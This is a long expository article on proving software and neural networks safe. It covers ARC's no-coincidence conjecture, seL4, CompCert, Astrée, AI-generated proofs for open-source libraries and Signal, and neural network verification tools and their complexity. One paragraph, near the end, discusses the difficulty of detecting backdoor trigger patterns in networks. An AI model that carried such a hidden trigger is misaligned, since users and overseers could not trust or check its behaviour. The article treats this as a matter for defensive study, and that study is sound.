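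V can therefore accept some circuits that lack P, which a proof checker must never do. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n combinations of the scrambled bits matter, and each has a 2^−n chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with a chance of about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P. If V cannot distinguish those circuits from the rest, it must also accept the other 63%. Acceptance shows that a circuit has a structure that makes P plausible, but it does not prove that the circuit will never output a dangerous value.

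This leniency also makes the conjecture believable. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why, suppose an ordinary circuit reads an n-bit input x and outputs LAUNCH or WAIT. We can build a reversible circuit that reads x, y and z, each n bits long. It returns all three unchanged if x causes a launch, and otherwise flips every bit of z. The new circuit has P exactly when the original never launches. With a strict verifier, every safe circuit would therefore have a short certificate of safety, including the hash program if it is safe. The lenient verifier can accept every circuit built this way, safe or dangerous, because such circuits are rare among random ones.

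Neyman first tried simpler versions, including one about ordinary circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output for nearly every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would not be surprising. Even without that problem, V could succeed without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. With reversible circuits, inputs that violate P can be too rare to find by sampling when n is large, even though a typical circuit has about 2^n of them.

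### Evidence and possible refutations

The evidence for the conjecture is limited, although the part stating that random circuits almost never have P is fairly secure. Hilton describes this part as a very weak consequence of a standard conjecture that random reversible circuits are hard to distinguish from random shuffles, and adds that ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if this part were false. Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent.

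There is much less evidence that every circuit with P has a short explanation. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small circuits, the reason a circuit had P was obvious from its structure. But small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so this only weakly supports the general claim. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up from March 2025, proves that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture would imply much stronger forms, given one extra assumption. This result makes the weak form more interesting, but it is not evidence that the weak form is true.

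Neyman thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the ZFC axioms. A proof would have to show that no circuit has P purely by chance, which is itself a claim about a lack of structure. ARC could still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

A refutation would have to show that every polynomial-time verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also rejects some circuit with P, whatever short advice it receives. One strange circuit with a short proof that it has P would not be enough, because the proof could serve as the advice. Neyman points out that a refutation could instead show that wrongly rejected circuits exist without identifying any.

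The conjecture might be false because of a flaw in its wording. Otherwise, a refutation would mean that some circuits have an extraordinarily unlikely property with no explanation that an efficient checker could use, even under a standard far looser than proof. Neyman writes that ARC might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson add that we should then expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models. That expectation is less certain, because one unexplained circuit for each verifier would refute the conjecture without showing that training tends to produce such circuits.

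### Wide neural networks as a baseline

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version of the conjecture for neural networks. To calculate what would count as a coincidence, they first needed random networks whose outputs are nearly independent. They studied networks with random weights and many neurons in each layer. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the result.

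Their main theorem, which relies on an established approximation for wide networks, concerns the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs. With the weights suitably scaled, this correlation shrinks towards zero from layer to layer exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average over a standard bell curve is zero. If two inputs have correlation 0 at one layer, their correlation at the next is

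(average of σ)² / (average of σ²).

For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32. Further layers push it towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network responds in nearly the same way to very different inputs. For tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero, the correlation stays at 0. Subtracting a constant from ReLU to make its average zero also keeps the correlation at 0.

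Dunbar and Aaronson state a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The property is that no input makes all n outputs negative, and the verifier must meet the same two conditions as Neyman's. As printed, however, the property is too common. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 2^−n chance of making every output negative, so we expect one such input per network on average. If the responses are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Defining the property over only half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number of such inputs would then be 2^(n/2).

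The theorem also guarantees less independence between outputs than reversible circuits have. For networks of practical width, the remaining dependence shrinks only polynomially, and making it exponentially small may require exponentially many neurons. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns networks with random weights, while training changes the weights to produce behaviour that random networks almost never show.

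## How large a program has been proved safe, and at what cost?

The limits from logic and complexity theory concern programs in general, and they don't determine how much people can prove about the particular programs they use. By 2009 researchers had proved very strong properties of an operating-system kernel with several thousand lines of code, and weaker properties of aircraft software with more than 100,000 lines. The work on the kernel took about 25 person-years. In 2026 AI models began to write such proofs for ordinary software with far less human labour.

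### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never make real software trustworthy. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody would want to read them, so their errors would go unnoticed.

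In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take that message on faith. They doubted it would ever appear, because they believed any large program has faults and the verifier would answer "NOT VERIFIED" after every correction.

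They also rejected the hope that proofs of small algorithms would eventually add up to proofs of large systems. They cited an estimate that more than half of the code in a production system consisted of user interfaces and error messages, for which nobody has a neat mathematical statement to prove.

The reply to the first part of the objection is to have a machine check the proof. A proof assistant checks line 150,000 as strictly as line 1. People still have to trust the checker, but it is a small program that thousands of users rely on for unrelated proofs, so it gets the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a single program's proof would never get. Even so, people have found bugs in checkers. People also still have to read the theorem itself to see whether it states what they wanted to know.

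Machine checking makes long and boring proofs acceptable, but somebody first has to write them. For thirty years that was the main obstacle.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, which shares out memory and processor time among all other programs. The seL4 kernel is deliberately small, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the human-readable form of machine instructions. In 2009 the Australian team that wrote it finished a proof in Isabelle that the C code always follows a much more abstract specification. The proof establishes what the kernel does in every situation, which includes never crashing and never performing an unsafe operation.

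The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation should achieve, an executable design derived from a Haskell prototype, and the C code. The team showed that the C code can do only what the design allows, and that the design can do only what the specification allows. A safety property that holds for every behaviour the specification allows therefore holds for the C code too.

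Each of these arguments needed inductive invariants. For example, the proof has to show that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap and that every reference leads to an object of the right kind. Every operation must preserve all these conditions together, like the conditions on x and y in the small example programs, but on a far larger scale.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not the assembly or startup code. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, all written by hand, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C, and would fill about 3,500 printed pages. No one on the team could keep all of it in mind, as the 1979 objection would lead us to expect.

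The whole project took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009), one of its leaders, attributed 12 of these to the proof about the kernel and 10 to general tools and theories that later projects could reuse. The team's main paper gives a slightly lower total for all the proof work, 20 person-years. The first version of the C code took two weeks to write and two months to debug and test.

By Heiser's count, testing found 16 bugs, and verification then found 160 in the C code and roughly 150 each in the design and the specification. So about a third of the bugs that verification found were in the specification, which states what the kernel should do.

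Heiser estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 6 person-years to verify, compared with 4 to 6 to build one by traditional engineering without proof. He put the cost of the project at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a certificate at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. By these figures, proof was already good value for software that needed such a certificate. Most software doesn't need one, and Heiser considered the method feasible only up to about 10,000 lines. At the project's overall rate of 300 verified lines per person-year, the ten million lines once estimated for missile defence would have taken more than 30,000 person-years.

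### CompCert and Astrée

The seL4 proof covered C code, but a processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. A faulty compiler could turn a program that never outputs LAUNCH into one that does. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that this cannot happen. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates it to 2005 and describes it as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification, because it is a realistic compiler that also speeds up the programs it translates.

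The theorem is that the compiled program does only what the C program was allowed to do, so a proof about the source also holds for the compiled code. This guarantee applies only if the C program never does anything the language leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array.

By 2009 CompCert's code and proofs came to about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. There is independent evidence that the proofs were worth the effort. The seL4 website quotes a 2011 study in which researchers tested compilers on randomly generated C programs. They found translation errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in the then-current development version of CompCert after about six CPU-years of testing.

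For software much larger than seL4, researchers had to prove a weaker property and automate the proof. Patrick Cousot's group in Paris began building the analyser Astrée in late 2001. It uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access to array positions that don't exist. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has none of these errors. The software had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The group later extended Astrée to the A380's software.

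Astrée generated the proof about the A340 software automatically. Its designers' work was to choose which conditions it could express, and that choice depended on the kind of program. This kind of flight-control software repeats one large loop at fixed intervals and doesn't request new memory while running, which makes it much easier to analyse than most software. But plain interval analysis still raised many false alarms. Some warned of overflow in counters that go up by at most 1 on each pass through the loop. The designers had Astrée compare each counter with the number of passes so far, which rules out overflow because a flight has a limited length. They added other kinds of condition for the formulas that smooth sensor readings. On one large program, these refinements cut the alarms from about 1,200 to 11.

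Astrée's result doesn't show that the aeroplane responds correctly to the pilot, because a program that always moved the rudder the wrong way could pass the same analysis. But such an analysis does establish the condition under which CompCert's theorem holds, since most of the errors it excludes are operations whose behaviour C leaves undefined.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification start-up, published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, a study of a similar property in existing software. It describes how Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Unlike the flight software, these libraries came from many projects, and nobody had written them with proof in mind.

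The researchers started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library being tested. A fuzzer tries only as many strings as time allows, so the researchers automatically turned the tests into formal specifications that cover every string up to a certain size. Claude then had to prove these specifications.

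EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property for each of the 239 entry points: on any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use at that point. An assertion is a condition a programmer writes into the code, and the program stops with an error if it is false. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

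Claude worked on compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. A mathematical model defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and the proof has to track these changes as the program runs. If a loop reads the input byte by byte, for example, the proof needs an invariant such as "the current position is never beyond the end of the input". The theorems are about the compiled code, so they hold even if the compiler translated the program incorrectly. Also, nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification.

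The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. One entry point to a parser, a program that works out the structure of a file or message, has 391 lines of C and needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 lines per line of C. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made up an example with 67 lines of proof per line of code to show how absurd such proofs would be.

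The comparison exaggerates how hard the parser was to verify. One line of C can become many machine instructions, and the compiled program also includes parts of the standard C library. Claude also had little reason to keep the proofs short, since only Rocq has to check them. The seL4 team had to write every line by hand and kept revising the proof as the kernel changed.

Some proof attempts failed because an input really did crash the program. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, and an attacker who controls the data can sometimes use this to take over the program.

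Two further experiments used specifications that required much more than not crashing. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method for compressing data, conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but the description itself could have been wrong, so the researchers tested whether it matches the Python that people use. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known special cases.

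The guarantee for the libraries does not cover functions that no entry point calls, so these may still crash. The model omits threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, and dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly. The researchers point out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically with glibc, a different and more complicated version of the standard C library. The theorems do not directly cover the copies those people run. Most of the more than one thousand projects that OSS-Fuzz tests still have no such proofs.

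### Proofs for more common machines

Within three weeks, two other groups had published proofs for the processors in ordinary computers and phones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete run of a small Linux program with glibc on an x86 processor. Zellic and V12, both security companies, started work in mid-September and used AI models under expert guidance.

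Much of the difficulty lay outside the program they wanted to verify. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller library in Anthropic's study, does on RISC-V. One routine it calls compares two pieces of text. The glibc version that runs on the companies' processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl, because glibc's programmers optimised it for speed.

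The theorem also assumes that the processor is the same model as in the companies' test machine, that the operating system does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, but limits what the program may output before the crash.

On 10 November Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) verifies compiled code for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. It proves properties much stronger than the absence of crashes, including that the two sides can establish a shared key in secret and be sure whom they are talking to. It also proves forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes secret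 again some time after such a theft.

An AI agent drafted the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean had checked it against the human-approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the verified code as 560 KB. An ARM instruction takes four bytes, so the code has at most 140,000 instructions, and the proofs have at least 46 lines per instruction. That ratio is not far from Anthropic's 33, although the properties are much richer.

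The Signal result covers less than its headline figures might suggest. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) says the verified program is a small test program built around Signal's library for two-person conversations, and contains only part of that library. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the verification also leaves out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks that use indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

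### How much cheaper proofs have become

AI agents quickly became better at writing proofs. In 2025 the software company Galois tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on interactive proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent could complete many complex steps by itself but needed an expert as its "project manager". In July 2025 Category, a blockchain company, spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. Its engineers wrote the proof by hand because agents were not yet good enough. In 2026 they said they would not be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of the same proof.

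That December, Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make verification common. He thought proofs were an especially good use for language models because the checker catches their mistakes. This removes the main reason for an expert to supervise each step. It also lets developers run many attempts in parallel and keep only those that succeed.

Computing time has replaced most of the human labour. In late 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result in pure mathematics that people had expected to take years to formalise. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is around 460 tokens per line of the finished proof, including the agents' reasoning and failed attempts.

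The agents needed better organization as well as more computing. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of what they had already done. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which others, so that each agent could work on a separate piece. The proofs about programs benefit from the same kind of division, because a proof about one function can be reused wherever the program calls it. Claude and AlphaProof Code benefited from working on software that people had designed in understandable pieces, just as SAT solvers benefit from the way people design industrial circuits.

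Proofs are becoming easier to produce at a time when they are more useful. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that engineers understand less of their programs now that AI agents write them, so they need another reason to believe the code is correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis worried that nobody would read the proofs, and by 2026 much of the code also had no human author who understood it.

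### Why "does not crash" is easier to state than "does nothing dangerous"

AI provers have reduced the work of finding a proof, but someone still has to choose the property and the model of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude from their work at a verification company that these choices are now the bottleneck. Anthropic's study largely avoided this problem by choosing a property that means the same thing for every program. The model of the processor and operating system determines which memory a program may use, and a write outside that memory is an error whether the program reads XML or controls a missile. Software could therefore generate the specifications from the existing tests, without anyone describing what the 123 libraries are for.

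Whether an output is dangerous depends on what happens after the program produces it. A program that outputs LAUNCH on every input and then exits normally satisfies the no-crash property. So does one that misreads a distance of 1,000 kilometres as 100 and passes the wrong figure to a program that decides whether to fire.

Ruling out memory errors is still useful, and usually necessary, for proving that a program never outputs LAUNCH. If an attacker can overwrite the program's memory, it may output LAUNCH even though its source code contains no such command. Without memory errors, it is possible to reason about the program's behavior from its source code.

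If the dangerous output is one exact value, a programmer can turn the LAUNCH property into a no-crash property by asserting, just before the program sends a command, that the command is not LAUNCH. A proof that no assertion ever fails proves that the program never reaches that point with LAUNCH as the command. This proof may need a much harder invariant than a proof about memory, because it has to show why the program never selects LAUNCH, but the property takes one line to state and the same tools can check it.

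If a program sends free text or network messages, its dangerous outputs can't be defined in a single line. Harmful messages have no common form, and the same message can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. Even Signal's properties, which cryptographers had studied for years, required extensive definitions. Chaudhuri and colleagues' 6.5 million lines of proof depend on specifications and a processor model that people have to trust. These total about 26,000 lines, about three times the length of seL4's C code.

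Short specifications can be wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three systems of AI agents to examine 161 small programming tasks, each with a formal specification in Lean, and found that 80 of the tasks had specifications that were arguably wrong. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the new provers, but he gains little confidence in a system from hearing that it is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different claims.

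The requirement "never LAUNCH unless two officers have turned their keys" is easy to specify wrongly. If the specification only forbids LAUNCH while the keys variable is "no", a program can satisfy it by setting the variable to "yes" itself and then launching, and a proof checker would accept the proof. The specification must also say that the variable can become "yes" only after signals from both locks.

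## Can it be proved of a neural network?

Researchers can prove safety properties of small neural networks over wide ranges of inputs, and of networks with more than a hundred million parameters if the inputs vary only a little. They cannot yet do this for large language models, partly because the models are too big and partly because nobody can write down exactly which texts are dangerous.

In a ReLU network, each neuron applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. If f is the function that the whole network computes, the usual property to prove is

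for every x in D, f(x) is in S,

where D is a region of inputs and S a set of safe outputs. For example, a network might turn five sensor readings into two scores, one for WAIT and one for LAUNCH, and issue the command with the higher score. D would then contain every combination of readings the sensors can produce, and S every pair of scores in which WAIT is ahead.

### A network with two neurons

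Suppose a network reads one number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and any output above 1.5 launches a missile. Interval analysis shows that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. Because this bound is above 1.5, it doesn't prove that the network will never launch a missile.

The alarm is false because the first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. We can prove the network is safe by splitting the region at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1.

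In a larger network, some neurons are undecided, meaning that the analysis cannot determine whether their input to ReLU is positive or negative. With k undecided neurons, there can be 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons. In each case the whole network is a linear function, so linear programming can quickly check whether it reaches a dangerous value. But 300 undecided neurons allow up to about 2 × 10^90 cases.

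Many cases may be impossible, such as the one in the example where both neurons would have to be positive at once. If a single layer of 300 neurons reads only two numbers, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 pieces. This is one reason networks with few inputs are easier to verify. If the layer instead reads a small colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, all 2^300 combinations of on and off can occur.

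Better bounds can also avoid splitting. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels and the total is 1, so the sum of the two neurons never exceeds 1, which proves safety. Interval analysis missed this because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same x. But the lines are only approximations. At x = 0 the first line is at ½ while the neuron outputs 0, and in deep networks such gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

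### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard method for linear programming to handle ReLU. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU formula, then adjusts them to fit, and splits the problem into two cases only if repeated adjustments fail.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, takes five measurements as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the properties that the system's engineers wrote: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise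 "clear of conflict". The early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Most leading tools now use a method called branch and bound. The tool first bounds the network's output over the whole region. If the bound rules out danger, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the network's output towards the dangerous values. If it finds none, it splits the region, or separates the two cases of one undecided neuron, and repeats the procedure on each part. It stops dividing a part once the bound there rules out danger, so it usually examines far fewer than 2^k cases.

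The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, is named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts to improve its bounds. The α values are slopes between 0 and 1. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any such slope, but some slopes give better bounds than others. In the example, slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons show only that the output is at least x, which could be −1. Slopes of ½ for both neurons show that the output is at least x/2 − x/2 = 0, which is the exact minimum.

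The β values let the tool use the constraint that a split adds. Suppose it needs an upper limit on −x in the half where x ≥ 0, but its fast calculation still lets x range from −1 to 1 and so gives a limit of 1. If β is positive, βx is never negative in this half, so adding it to −x cannot make the limit too low. With β = 1 the total is 0, which is the exact maximum of −x in this half. A graphics processor can do such calculations for many parts of the region at once.

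### Results from 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

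| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | every state within set limits, 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | one image, each pixel changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | one image, each pixel changed slightly | 36 of 45, all unsafe |
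| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | one image, with between one and all 150,528 values changed | 18 of 18 |

For ACAS Xu, 139 of the properties hold and 47 fail. Two other tools also proved or disproved every property within the 116-second limit for each.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool handled VGGNet-16 but failed on 77 problems about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, multiply signals together and use other functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. *ReluSplitter*, another problem set in the competition, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

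The image proofs also establish much less than "never LAUNCH". Each covers only pictures close to one given picture, so a thousand such proofs don't cover a picture that isn't close to any of the thousand. A full proof would have to cover every realistic picture, and as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, there is usually no precise definition of which inputs are realistic. The controller proofs come closest to the LAUNCH property because they cover every state in the permitted range, but those controllers have only a few thousand parameters.

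The tools make mistakes. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN once, and another tool, NeuralSAT, 94 times, for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer problems were safe, but this is hard to assess because the problems' designers had already removed those for which they could find a counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "safe" might have done just as well. The competition does not yet require a checkable proof with each "safe" verdict, though its organisers eventually want to.

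### Rounding errors

Most of these tools reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at roughly x = 15.000003. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would not be valid for the program that runs.

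Even the order of additions matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round to different results. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, and Manino and colleagues report that in neural networks the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs.

The competition's organisers have had to decide which arithmetic to use when judging results. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score as correct. In 2026 a counterexample could count against another tool's proof only if it satisfied the conditions exactly on one fixed version of the software.

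A wide safety margin makes rounding errors easier to handle. In the two-neuron example, the output is at most 1 and the danger begins at 1.5, so rounding errors of around one part in ten million cannot cause a launch. For a deep network, the proof also has to bound how much such errors can grow as they pass through the layers.

The alternative is to verify the code that runs the network, with its actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%.

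### How hard is it in theory?

Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network produce a dangerous output is NP-complete, so proving that none does is coNP-complete, as it is for circuits. The Reluplex paper announced the NP-completeness result, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in its proof. The original proof used the dangerous input itself as the certificate, without showing that this list of real numbers can always be written down in a reasonable amount of space. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of the active neurons, from which linear programming can recover a dangerous input.

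To show that the problem is hard, one builds a network that imitates a 3-SAT formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes NOT x, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) computes x OR y OR z. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network also has to detect values in between. The Reluplex paper's test for this accepted every value from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

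ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½),

which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1, as long as x stays in that range. This is the two-neuron network from the example, shifted by ½.

They also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) and a single output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that, for such networks, the problem is hard for any region of inputs that contains at least a small ball. Choosing a region with a simpler shape therefore doesn't help in the worst case.

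These results concern the worst-case networks, but the hardness does not depend on carefully chosen weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a result by Soltanalian on networks with randomly disturbed weights. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over these disturbances.

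Wurm also classifies harder questions, such as whether a network has a backdoor, a trigger pattern that causes the dangerous output whatever the rest of the input. Answering this requires finding a trigger and then checking it against every input. Wurm proves that for triggers made from a fixed set of values, no polynomial number of ordinary verification queries can settle the question, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. If a memory fault might change the weights, verification becomes harder still, even for networks without ReLUs, because unknown weights then multiply unknown signals.

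### Networks that run in a loop

A network that steers an aircraft runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied networks whose four outputs, each between 0 and 1, are fed back in as the next input. They proved that, even if no layer has more than four neurons, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a dangerous point.

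The proof turns any Turing machine into a network of this kind. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and another stores the machine's state together with the rest of the tape. The tape is written in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3, because in binary two different tapes can give the same number, as 0.0111… and 0.1 do. A number that begins with 1 is then at most ½, and one that begins with 3 is at least 5/6. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, and this gap lets such a function read the first digit.

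The region to be verified also contains numbers with other digits, which do not represent any tape and might reach the dangerous region by accident. The fourth number permanently flags a run as soon as it reads an invalid digit, and the third number is working space.

If the loop can run only a limited number of times, the problem is decidable but can still be very hard. It is NP-complete if the limit is at most about as large as the description of the problem. If the limit is written in decimal, a 100-digit number can allow nearly 10^100 passes, and even a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long certificate.

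The undecidability depends on numbers with unlimited digits, which give the loop unlimited memory. Four 32-bit numbers have at most 2^128 combinations, so on a real computer the question is decidable in principle. In practice, if a controller's network is deep or runs for many steps, making it narrower does not make it easy to verify.

### Compact proofs

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use the same general strategy for every network. A person who understands how a particular network works might find a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 networks, each trained from different random starting weights, were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

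They first worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to give the parts of its input different weights. Here each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, so a 40 gets roughly 480 times as much weight as a 35. The network then copies a weighted mixture of its inputs to the output, and the largest number dominates that mixture.

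The theorem in each proof is a lower limit on accuracy over all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs. A proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation gives a valid limit for any network of this design, and the record of that calculation on one network. The calculation makes up almost all of the length, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies, and these four show the trade between length and precision:

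| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without one algebraic trick | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |

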